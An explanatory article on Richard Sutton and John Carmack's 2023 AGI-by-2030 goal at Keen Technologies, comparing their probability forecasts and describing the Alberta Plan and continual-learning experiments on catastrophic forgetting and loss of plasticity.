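# Richard Sutton's and John Carmack's forecasts of AGI by 2030 at Keen Technologies

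## What Sutton and Carmack announced in September 2023

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error. John Carmack was the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake. On 25 September 2023, in Edmonton, the two announced that they would work together at Keen Technologies. Carmack had founded the company the year before to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn and do the wide range of things people can. They gave themselves until 2030 to build a prototype.

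The 2030 date is a target, and the written announcement attaches no probability to it. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific adviser, issued the release, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). Its only sentence about 2030 describes the two men as "deeply focused on developing a genuine AI prototype by 2030", which includes "establishing, advancing and documenting AGI signs of life". A team can seriously pursue such a goal and still think it will probably miss, so the sentence doesn't show how likely Sutton and Carmack thought they were to succeed.

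The public record of their remarks that day contains no percentage either. Amii had advertised a 45-minute conversation that evening between Carmack and Michael Bowling, a colleague of Sutton's at the university, and its listing, *Fireside Chat* (2023), shows a sold-out room and a live stream. A page for the announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton partner to accelerate development of AGI* (2023), followed under Sutton's name on 5 October, without a transcript. Snyder (2023) interviewed both men for the Canadian business outlet The Logic in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* and reported dates but no odds. So did Taproot Edmonton's local account, *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*, and Thubron's article for the technology site TechSpot, *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence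 by 2030*, which quoted from the announcement video. Sutton or Carmack may have given a probability for 2030 on stage, but none of these reporters mentioned one. Both have given percentages on other occasions, for events they defined differently.

### Two careers and a five-person company

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called an agent acts, observes the result, and receives a numerical reward. It has to find the behaviour that brings the most reward over time, which is difficult because reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. Temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's main contributions, has the agent predict future reward at every step and correct each prediction against the next one, so it can learn before the final outcome is known. Sutton also co-wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto, and the two shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's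 best-known prize.

Before joining Keen, Sutton held both the professorship and a post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He became DeepMind's first adviser in 2010, and in 2017 it chose him, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski to lead its first research office outside the UK, in Edmonton. The office lasted less than six years. The Canadian Press' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind* (2023) reported that, according to a spokesperson that January, Edmonton was more expensive to run than DeepMind's other international sites because it was the only one DeepMind managed directly. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office*, citing an internal memo, described the closure as part of wider cost cuts at the parent company.

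DeepMind offered its Edmonton researchers places elsewhere, but Sutton left. Money may explain the closure better than it explains his departure, which Snyder thought was partly due to Google's growing attention to large language models (LLMs). An LLM, the technology behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained mainly to predict human-written text, then adjusted by further training before it is deployed. Sutton worried that enthusiasm for these models was pulling attention away from more basic questions. In May 2023 he announced a non-profit, OpenMind Research, and he and two former DeepMind colleagues, Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, pledged to use it to carry out the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme, as Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported. The Keen partnership came four months later and did not replace this work. Sutton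 also kept his university chair and his role at Amii.

Carmack came from much further outside the field. He co-founded id Software, whose games became the model for later first-person shooters, ran the rocket company Armadillo Aerospace, and then became chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality firm that Meta bought in 2014. In November 2019 he announced that he would turn to AGI, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Carmack wondered how he would fare with a problem whose solution was not in sight, and wanted to try one before he got too old. He thought he had a "non-negligible chance of making a difference" and justified the choice by "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic", a half-joking reference to a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. He stayed at Meta as a part-time consultant until December 2022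 and afterwards complained of its bureaucracy and inefficiency.

In an August 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack said he had been choosing between working on AGI and cheap nuclear fission. Fission looked feasible to him, but it would have needed a decent-sized organisation and a good deal of politics, while AGI seemed to be something one person could push forward.

Keen raised $20 million in August 2022 from a group that included Sequoia Capital, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Shopify's Tobi Lütke and the chip designer Jim Keller. Thubron put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at more than $13 billion, about 650 times Keen's funding. Keen had five people when Sutton joined. *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, a post on the blog Notes by Lex that summarizes a talk Carmack gave in 2025, puts the team at six. Sutton left in July 2026 to found Oak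 Lab.

### The wording of the 2030 target

The release is the partners' most formal statement of their goal for 2030, but each also described the goal in his own way that day.

| Speaker | What was due, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in the release | "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", with "AGI signs of life" | Amii |
| Sutton, to The Logic | Fundamental algorithms that could feed into an artificially intelligent program by 2030 (reporter's paraphrase) | Snyder |
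| Sutton, at the announcement | 2030 as a target for a "prototype AI to show signs of life" | Thubron |
| Carmack, to The Logic | A prototype, by around 2030, with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child (reporter's paraphrase) | Snyder |
| Carmack, at the announcement | "six, seven, eight years out from something really big and important being publicly visible" | Thubron |

Sutton's goal is smaller than Carmack's. Sutton's remark to The Logic would be correct if Keen had algorithms in 2030 that could feed into a program, even if nobody had yet combined them. Carmack's toddler would be a complete system. His remark at the September 2023 announcement points to a date between 2029 and 2031, but it does not specify what will become visible or who will have built it. The Logic also reported that Keen was aiming only "loosely" at the toddler.

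All of them fall well short of AGI as most people use the word. Dallas Innovates, a Texas business outlet that profiled Carmack in early 2023, defined AGI as machines able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. Taproot Edmonton used a stricter definition, a system that learns as people do but with far greater speed and capacity. A toddler meets neither definition, but some headlines about the announcement did not make that distinction.

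Snyder linked the 2030 date to hardware, grouping Sutton with the experts who expected it to be good enough for general intelligence by about then. Adequate hardware would not mean that anyone knew what to run on it, and press accounts conflict on whether Sutton thought existing methods were enough. Thubron reported that Sutton considered AGI infeasible with current coding techniques, while TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* reported that he considered it feasible with current technology. Both articles drew on coverage by The Register. Thubron's version fits better with the partners' other statements, since they were proposing to spend years looking for new algorithms.

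Carmack had used the phrase "signs of life" on the Fridman podcast a year before the partnership used it. When Fridman asked what it meant, Carmack gave the example of a toddler with a learning disability who can still engage with a favourite TV show or video game and whom people can teach in a recognisably human way. A system could meet this standard with little skill, but it would have to learn much as a person does. A program that passes a bar exam but cannot learn a new game by playing it and remember it the next week would not obviously count.

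Carmack cared about this stage because he thought it would make full AGI a matter of engineering. In his view, once such a system exists, engineers and specialists in child development can work on its education. They can return it to an earlier saved state after a bad lesson, or teach two copies in different ways and compare the results, repeating this until they find a good route through the curriculum. At that point, he told Fridman, the rest would be "a done deal". The argument assumes that a toddler-level learner would keep improving under better teaching, and Carmack offered no evidence for that beyond the human case. He did think the step from animal to human intelligence was smaller than people like to believe, which, if true, would make the assumption more plausible.

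Carmack also said the system would not need a body. He thought simulated worlds could supply most of what the physical world does, and his years in aerospace had convinced him that working with real hardware in real time was an enormous handicap.

Carmack admitted that he could not say how they would reach AGI. "We don't even have line of sight," he told Snyder, explaining that researchers did not yet have a list of problems A, B and C to work through. He said they knew there were a number of problems and had reason to think that none required "some inhuman level of insight". At the announcement he said that no one in the field knew how to reach AGI, then added that "there is not that much left to do".

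Those two remarks are in tension, because someone who cannot yet see the solution is badly placed to judge how much work remains. Carmack gave his grounds for the second in the podcast, where he bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He based this on the recent history of machine learning, in which the important advances had, in his view, turned out to be relatively simple. That pattern is reasonable to notice, but the figure of six is a guess about insights nobody has found yet.

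### The case for a small team

The envelope argument also explains why Carmack thought five people might be enough. If the missing ideas are few and simple, the finished program may be short enough that one person could conceivably write it. He estimated tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions for a web browser or an operating system. Headcount and money would then matter less than choosing the right research approach, and both partners believed that most of the industry was pursuing the same wrong one.

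The charge of "groupthink" was that AI companies and researchers followed one another too closely. Sutton complained to Snyder of "copycatting", as ChatGPT's success led company after company to build its own chatbot. Carmack's statement in the release described a field rich in capital, computing power and data but "dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs". He had told Fridman that researchers at Google, OpenAI and Meta all talk to one another, and that any of these companies can reproduce another's result within a month or two. He also said that older papers go unread, including ideas that people abandoned in the 1990s because the computers of the day could run only toy versions of them.

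The two proposed to look instead at what Carmack called "agency and the temporal". Agency here means having goals and acting on them. At a conference in Edmonton that May, Sutton had distinguished AI that serves as a tool from AI that is an agent, and insisted that the first kind cannot turn into the second by accident. Taproot Edmonton quoted him as saying "it takes a lot of work". "The temporal" means that an agent's experience arrives in order and that the agent has to keep learning as it does. Most of the networks of 2022 seemed to Carmack to lack this. He told Fridman that they take an input and produce an output, and that however impressive the output, such a network is "not close to a being".

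Carmack's example was Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play many Atari games and do a range of other tasks. He admired it, but pointed out that it had not learned the games by playing them. It had learned from the play of reinforcement learning systems, each trained on one game with a reward rule that programmers wrote by hand, and it had no motivation of its own to play. He still expected methods of this kind to produce trillions of dollars of value by turning one human task after another into a narrow problem with a measurable score. But he doubted that they would reach work that has no clear score, such as contributing to a strategy meeting.

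Sutton and Carmack had a diagnosis and a direction. Clark (2023) went further in the AI newsletter *Import AI 342*, writing that they were joining forces because they thought they had "a specific path to building AGI". That is a fair description of Sutton, who had a 12-step plan, but it is harder to reconcile with Carmack's remarks about line of sight.

Carmack's own account of the industry also gives a reason to doubt Keen's prospects. If large laboratories can copy any published result within weeks, and the missing insights are short enough to write on an envelope, then a small company that finds one will not keep it to itself for long. This does little to weaken the idea that five people could contribute something important, but it makes Carmack's hope, which he stated cheerfully at the event, that success "could make me a trillionaire" less plausible.

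Sutton made the more modest claim. He told the audience that other companies had thousands of technical staff and were spending billions of dollars on AGI, and he called it "truly audacious" for a team as small as Keen's to think it could compete. He thought it could, "or at least we can make a contribution".

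## What the probabilities for 2030 refer to

Sutton has repeatedly put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25%, though a Chinese reporter quoted him at 10% in July 2026. Carmack gave 60% for 2030 in early 2023. The two men were forecasting different events, so the gap between their numbers doesn't show that they were far apart when they joined forces. If Sutton's 10% refers to the same event as his 25%, his estimate has fallen by more than half.

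### Three events

Sutton's slides *Creating Human-level AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, define human-level AI as an achievement of both science and engineering. It is reached when people understand the principles of intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". The definition is unusual in requiring that understanding. If a laboratory built a machine as intelligent as people by enlarging existing models, without knowing why it worked, most people would call it human-level AI, but it would meet only the engineering half of Sutton's definition.

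A deep understanding of intelligence means that people know what intelligence is and how it works, even if nobody has built anything yet. Human-level AI in Sutton's sense requires this understanding, so the understanding must be at least as likely as human-level AI by any given date. It would also be hard to tell when people had reached it, since a correct theory might be published years before a working machine convinced anyone.

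The signs-of-life prototype is the early, toddler-like system that Sutton and Carmack set as their target for 2030. It would ordinarily come before human-level AI. Whether it would come before or after understanding is less certain, because a team might stumble on a working prototype before it had a good theory of why it worked.

None of these events has a precise threshold. Sutton's slides describe intelligence as "a matter of degree, not yes or no", and as dependent on the observer.

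### Sutton's one in four

The slides are undated, but one has a chart of progress in computer Go that ends in 2014. Sutton extended its trend to predict a computer world champion in 2025, so he almost certainly drew the chart before March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The slides most likely date from January 2015, when the institute held a conference on the future of AI, but this is unconfirmed.

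Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving, which leaves 40% for some time after 2040. The 10% matches another slide, where he put the chance that it eventually happens at about 90% and said human self-destruction could prevent it.

Sutton introduced the dates with "No one knows of course" and called them an educated guess. The slides that follow show a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months, or grows about a thousandfold in 15 years. Sutton did not show how he derived the percentages from this growth.

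He was still giving the same odds seven years later. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) recounts a talk at the University of Alberta in the summer of 2022, in which he said there was about a one-in-four chance of someone creating an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030. He expected the odds to rise steeply with each later year as computing became cheaper. He gave the talk about a year before the Keen announcement, so it probably reflects what he thought when he joined Carmack.

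In March 2025, after winning the Turing Award, Sutton repeated his one-in-four estimate for 2030 and gave even odds for 2040. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* describes the predicted achievement once as human-like intelligence and once as "something resembling AGI". The second phrase is probably the reporter's, since Sutton dislikes the term AGI, according to the same article. In both 2022 and 2025, his odds were for anyone succeeding, not for Keen in particular.

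One restatement gives the probabilities for a different event, understanding the fundamentals of intelligence. DataFunTalk's *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning, Reinforcement Learning* summarizes a podcast in which Sutton put this at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. The podcast is apparently the one that Amii released in October 2024. Amii's page for the episode, *Rich Sutton’s New Path for AI*, mentions his belief that a fuller understanding may come soon, but gives no probabilities. If the summary is right, Sutton gave the same probabilities five months later for building something human-like. The two forecasts are consistent if he expects the building to follow almost immediately. He may also think of the two as one achievement, as the definition in his slides suggests.

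### The 10% from Shanghai

On 19 July 2026, in the week he announced Oak Lab, Sutton spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. An audience member asked what the "ChatGPT moment" would look like for AI that learns from experience. Sutton said nobody could answer that precisely, and instead gave what he called his standard prediction for when people will understand intelligence at a deep level. He put the probability at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to Jin (2026) in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

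"Standard" is an odd word for it, because he had been putting the probability for 2030 at 25% for a decade. The quotation was published in Chinese, and without a recording to check it against, a mistake by an interpreter or reporter remains possible.

*重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (Jin, 2026) contains an interview from the same afternoon in which Sutton gave 2040 as the median year for general intelligence to arrive, perhaps ten years sooner or twenty years later. He presented this as the industry's estimate. The interview gives some support to the 50% for 2040. It does not include the 10% figure, although a range that begins in 2030 fits 10% better than 25%.

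Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, written for the Shanghai outlet The Paper, that Sutton told the forum AGI might need another 5, 10 or even 20 years. Sutton said this while explaining that nobody can yet implement OaK, his design for an agent that sets its own problems and plans with what it learns. Even five years from July 2026 is 2031, but these are round numbers and he attached no probabilities to them.

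If the 10% is accurate, Sutton's estimate for human-level AI by 2030 fell from 25% to at most 10%. The 25% in the slides was for human-level AI, and the 10% in the Shanghai answer was for understanding intelligence. Under Sutton's definition, understanding is the easier of the two, so its probability by 2030 is an upper limit on that of human-level AI.

Another forecast from 2026 is easy to confuse with these, but it concerns energy use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton's Oak Lab co-founder Khurram Javed said that a trillion-parameter model running on 20 watts could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton agreed, reasoning that doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years, so the goal is plausible if 2,000 watts would be enough today. Over five years, the same rate gives only a tenfold improvement, so 200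 watts would have to be enough today. Sutton also said that a single design able to handle everything from small movements to abstract plans was "within reach", but he gave no odds.

### Carmack's 60%

Carmack's 60% figure comes from Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. The magazine's introduction describes it as the chance of "achieving initial success in AGI by 2030", but Carmack's own phrase was "clear signs of life in 2030". He recalled putting the chance of that at 50-50 three or four years earlier, around 2019. He said three years of research had not changed his mind, except that he had "probably even slightly bumped it up to maybe a 60% chance". For 2050 he gave about 95%.

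Carmack then explained what he meant by signs of life. He wanted a being running on computers "that most people recognize as intelligent and conscious" and that was "sort of on the same level of what we humans are doing". It need not yet have much economic effect. Later in the same interview he described his goal as the equivalent of a toddler, conscious and able to learn but unable to multiply numbers. That is a much less demanding standard, and the 60% is harder to interpret because Carmack did not say which description it referred to.

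He also called it "very likely that this is going to happen in the 2030s". His 60% for 2030 leaves at most 40% for all later years, so he was either speaking loosely or referring to a different milestone, possibly full AGI.

Carmack's 60% is the chance that anyone achieves AGI by 2030. He was much less hopeful about his own research, which he said "might pan out, it probably won't", and he thought it would be hubristic to expect to beat OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. He justified the investment by supposing it had "a couple percent chance" of a return worth trillions. Two per cent of one trillion dollars is $20 billion, a thousand times what Keen had raised, so the investment could make sense even though he expected it to fail.

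| Event | Speaker and date | By 2030 | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Sutton, probably January 2015 | 25% | 50% by 2040, 10% never | Sutton |
| AI "not unlike human beings" | Sutton, summer 2022 | about 25% | rising each year | Amii |
| Understanding intelligence | Sutton, apparently October 2024 | 25% | 50% by 2040 | DataFunTalk |
| Human-like intelligence | Sutton, March 2025 | 25% | 50% by 2040 | BetaKit |
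| Understanding intelligence | Sutton, July 2026 | 10% | 50% by 2040 | Jin |
| Signs of life | Carmack, about 2019 | 50% | none given | Dallas Innovates |
| Signs of life | Carmack, early 2023 | 60% | 95% by 2050 | Dallas Innovates |

### Whether the partners disagreed

Suppose that nobody can build human-level AI without first building a signs-of-life prototype. Then every possible future with human-level AI by 2030 also contains a prototype by 2030, and the prototype must be at least as probable:

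P(prototype by 2030) ≥ P(human-level AI by 2030)

One person could hold both Carmack's 60% for a prototype and Sutton's 25% for human-level AI. That person would give 25% to both events happening by 2030, 35% to a prototype without human-level AI, and 40% to neither.

Carmack did think of the events in that order. According to transcript.lol's transcript of his interview with Fridman, the schooling he described was meant to end with a "universal remote worker" that could do any job people do through a computer.

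The compatibility of the two forecasts shows little, however, because any number from Sutton between 0 and 60% would have been compatible too. Anyone who holds both forecasts must also believe that if a prototype appears by 2030, there is a 42% chance (25 divided by 60) that human-level AI appears by 2030 too. That is a strong claim, since a prototype finished in 2029 would have to reach human level very quickly. Carmack might have accepted it, because he expected only engineering to remain by then, but he gave no timetable for that engineering.

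The argument also depends on how far apart the two events are, and Carmack's words to Dallas Innovates put them close together. If his 60% was for a being on the human level, he and Sutton were forecasting almost the same thing, and Carmack thought it more than twice as likely. His demand that most people recognize the being as conscious could even reverse the order of the two events, since the public might accept a machine as fully intelligent and still refuse to call it conscious.

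More evidence supports the toddler reading, since Carmack used that comparison when speaking to Fridman and Dallas Innovates, and again at the launch of the partnership. But he gave the 60% in the same answer as the more demanding description, so he was probably more optimistic than Sutton about 2030, though these remarks don't show by how much.

### What the passing years do to the 25%

The probability that a 2015 forecast gives to AGI by 2030 falls as the years pass without AGI. How much it falls depends on how Sutton spread his 25% over the period, which he did not specify. The simplest choice is to spread it evenly from January 2015 to January 2030, at about 1.7 percentage points a year, and to spread the next 25% evenly over the 2030s.

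By July 2026, eleven and a half years had passed, and they had carried 19.2 points. If the event did not happen in that time, those points are gone. Of the original 25, 5.8 remain for the period before 2030, and of the original 100, 80.8 remain in total. Dividing by that total makes the surviving possibilities add up to 100% again:

- by 2030: 5.8 ÷ 80.8 ≈ 7%
- by 2040: (5.8 + 25) ÷ 80.8 ≈ 38%
- never: 10 ÷ 80.8 ≈ 12%

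The 10% for 2030 that Yicai reported is close to the 7%, so the passage of time alone could explain Sutton's drop from 25%. But his 50% for 2040 is well above 38%. If human-level AI had not arrived by 2030, the chance of it arriving in the next ten years would be 33% (25 out of 75) on the 2015 numbers and 44% (40 out of 90) on the Shanghai numbers. If the report is accurate, Sutton had become more hopeful about the 2030s.

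His other remarks that day fit this pattern. He told reporters he was somewhat disappointed with the past eight years because the industry had turned to learning from human data and neglected learning from experience. He expected that in another eight years the field would accept learning from experience as widely as it now accepts LLMs.

The calculation assumes that the slides date from January 2015 and that "by 2030" means by the start of that year. Counting to the end of 2030 and 2040 instead gives 9% and 39%. The assumption that the probability is spread evenly over the years affects the results more. Sutton tied the odds to the falling price of computing, which would put more of the 25% into the later years. If the yearly chance rises in a straight line from zero in 2015 until 2030, with the 2030s unchanged, the results are 12% and 41%. The reported 10% falls between the 2030 results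 for the even spread and the rising chance.

It also treats human-level AI and a deep understanding of intelligence as the same event, and assumes that this event has not happened yet. Sutton would agree with the second point, since he told Sequoia Capital's podcast that fluent use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Someone who thinks the models of 2026 have already reached human level would reject the exercise. It is based only on the date and leaves out other evidence, including that Sutton's forecasts can be too cautious, as when he projected a computer Go champion for 2025.

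In March 2025, Sutton gave BetaKit his original forecast of 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. By the same arithmetic, those figures should already have fallen to about 10% and 40%. A 25% chance over fifteen years requires a yearly chance of about 2%, but with less than five years left, it requires about 6%. Sutton may have come to think that progress had sped up that much, but he told the same reporter that LLMs would not lead to full intelligence. It seems more likely that he was repeating familiar round numbers, and that he could have made the Shanghai correction to 10% earlier.

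## The Alberta Plan as a route to a 2030 prototype

Sutton published his route to a prototype a year before he joined Keen. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out 12 steps under the heading "Roadmap to an AI Prototype". They described it as a plan for the next five to ten years and gave no date for any step. Counted from 2022, that range runs from 2027 to 2032, which includes 2030, but they did not single out that year.

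The Alberta Plan argues that an agent must keep learning from its own experience, because the world is far larger than any agent and nobody can train one in advance for everything it will meet. On this view, existing AI falls short because it cannot learn this way well, and researchers need to find better learning algorithms before it can.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and his students call their starting point the big world hypothesis. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton argued that the world must be more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. Javed, who wrote a paper on the hypothesis, added that even the two largest AI systems in existence could not fully model each other. Any agent has to rely on rough approximations, and Sutton thinks it should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

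One objection is that this problem affects only small agents and will shrink with more computing power. Researchers have often modelled the big world by capping an agent's capacity. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) concede in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that such caps can be ad hoc and may limit the benefit of scaling an agent up. They instead treat the agent as part of the world it learns about, which constrains it however large it grows. That seems a good answer, and the hypothesis itself is hard to dispute.

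Training in advance may still work, because an agent may need only general skills if it can learn the details of a job while doing it. LLMs already do some of this through their context, the text they take in while working. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that they remember nothing from one conversation to the next unless they keep notes. Those notes may help a lot, however. Sequoia's Sonya Huang also pointed out that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators and then adjust for real roads.

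Javed replied that engineers have to build each simulator and correct it whenever it turns out to be wrong. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what to simulate. He accepted that context is useful but thought some changes are too fundamental to handle that way. For example, people who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, and spend two or three years learning to walk by watching their feet.

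Javed's reply is convincing for tasks that no expert yet understands, but less so for ordinary office work. The big world hypothesis implies that an agent with frozen weights will do worse than an otherwise equal agent that keeps learning, but not that the frozen agent will fall short of any particular standard, such as human-level performance.

### Whether an LLM could be the starting point

In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel agreed that AI would eventually do most of its learning from experience, but asked why an LLM could not be the base for that learning. Training on human text gives a model reasonable first guesses, some of which are right, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

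Sutton answered that a first guess has to be about something. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test its guesses. An LLM learns what a person would say, but its training does not define the right thing to say. Patel objected that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and learns from its mistakes. Sutton replied that the token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. He added that a model in use does not change when something unexpected happens.

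This is a fair criticism of a model trained only on text. But Patel pointed out that developers also train LLMs with reinforcement learning, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That model did seem to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is special because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Given this concession, the lack of a goal is no longer an objection to LLMs in general, and the remaining question is how many other kinds of work can supply a goal and a test of success.

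His other objection was historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods that improve with more computing power keep overtaking methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad but in practice always has been, because researchers become locked into it. He said he was speculating about the psychology. Even if he is right about how researchers will behave, that does not limit what LLMs can do.

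By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much training before release as they liked, and that his only big disagreement was with stopping afterwards. He cited a commercial example of continual learning, the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, whose weights change as data comes in from users. But he did not think anyone could take an existing LLM and start updating it with the algorithms he and Sutton have in mind. Those algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so a model would have to train with them from the beginning. On this view, Patel's foundation could be human text but not an existing LLM.

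Patel also argued that people begin by imitating. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could work out how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic without copying their elders. Sutton agreed about the seal but called such learning a small addition to trial and error, since nobody shows an infant which muscles to move. He thought that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. On that view, a toddler-like prototype is a sensible target because building it would complete most of the hard work.

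Huang asked whether the remaining obstacles were engineering and privacy, since a company could already update a model's weights after every conversation. Javed said it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap". An update from a single example damages what the network has already learned. Cursor gets around this by pooling data from many users, but that doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific.

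### The agent and the 12 steps

The agent in the plan has four parts:

- **Perception** turns the stream of observations into a state, which is a summary of the situation the agent is in.
- **Policies** choose actions on the basis of the state.
- **Value functions** predict how much reward, or how much of some other quantity, will follow.
- **The transition model** predicts the next state and reward if the agent takes a given action.

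Sutton used chess to explain the value function to Patel. Capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move. To plan, the agent uses the transition model to predict the results of possible actions, evaluates them with the value functions and adjusts its policies. Planning runs in the background, while the other parts have to process each moment of experience as it arrives. Every part keeps learning, with no separate training period.

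Sutton and colleagues start with the simplest setting in which each problem arises and then combine the solutions.

| Steps | Subject | What the agent should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Representation | Learn from labelled examples as the right answers change, first with given features and then by finding new ones |
| 3–6 | Prediction and control | Predict a continuous stream of experience and act to raise its average reward |
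| 7–9 | Planning | Use a learned model that looks one step ahead; step 8 is the first complete prototype |
| 10–11 | Abstraction | Set itself subtasks, solve them and plan with the results; step 11 is Oak |
| 12 | Intelligence amplification | Make a person or another agent better and faster at deciding |

The steps are loosely ordered, and the researchers expected to work on several at once. They also warned that the first prototype would be "weak and limited in many ways". Keen could therefore build a prototype in the plan's sense by 2030 without coming close to the toddler-level AI Carmack described.

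Step 2 is to work out how a network can keep creating useful features, the internal signals it uses to describe its input, when it has room for only a limited number. It has to discard some features to make space for others without harming its performance in the meantime. The paper calls this "supervised feature finding". Sutton now calls it continual deep learning, and he told Sequoia Capital that it is "almost the most important" step because it makes everything else possible. The structure of the plan supports this view. Steps 3 and 4 repeat the earlier work in harder settings, and step 8 uses the feature finding of step 2 inside a complete agent, which needs a network that keeps learning to keep its model of the world up to date.

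### Two ways a network stops learning

When a neural network learns something new, it tends to lose what it knew, quickly and drastically, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. A person with this problem would forget English after learning French. Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which the network gradually loses its ability to learn new things, as if each new language were harder for a person to learn until they could learn none.

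Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The first part of his cure concerns the step size, which sets how far a weight moves in response to an error. In the simple linear learner of step 1, each weight changes like this:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

Many methods use one step size for the whole network, but Sutton wants the system to learn a separate one for each weight. If the error and the input are both 1, a weight with a step size of 0.1 changes by 0.1, while a weight with a step size of 0.0001 changes by only 0.0001. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change little of what the network had learned. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed et al., 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, treats step sizes as the means of controlling what a network keeps and what it forgets.

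Sutton published a way to learn them in 1992, called IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta). *Learning to Forget* (2026) gives its rule:

change in log step size = meta-step size × error × input × trace

The meta-step size is a small constant, and the trace is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as before, the earlier steps were too small and the step size grows. If it pushes the weight back, the earlier steps were too large and the step size shrinks. This version is for a linear learner. In a deep network, changing one layer also alters the input to the next, so it is harder to tell which weight was responsible for the result.

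### The 2024 experiments on plasticity

The second part of the solution is to keep giving the network new features. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested an algorithm called continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce error. Continual backpropagation also replaces the least useful units with new random ones.

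The algorithm estimates a unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. A replacement unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it does not change the network's output. The algorithm then protects the new unit from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. The algorithm rarely replaces units. In one experiment, it replaced one of the 512 units in the last layer about every 200 updates.

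In the first test, networks learned a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet picture collection, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks did not get harder. Networks using ordinary backpropagation got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. Continual backpropagation maintained its performance over 5,000 tasks and did better than the other methods tested.

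The second test used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and added five classes at a time. The researchers compared a network trained on the classes in sequence with one trained from scratch on all the classes so far. Earlier learning helped at first, but it began to hurt after 40 classes, and with all 100 the sequentially trained network was 5% less accurate. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap, and the network trained with it ended at 76% accuracy.

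In the third test, which is closest to Sutton's own interests, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the friction of the floor changed every two million time steps. PPO, a widely used algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, PPO kept improving throughout the 50-million-step experiment.

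The experiments are strong evidence that standard methods can lose plasticity, but the abstract overstates the result in saying that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity can maintain it indefinitely. With a penalty on large weights, a standard technique that adds no randomness, the ImageNet networks kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty also worked when the friction of the ant's floor kept changing, but when friction was constant, it made the weights so small that the ant could not stick to good behaviour.

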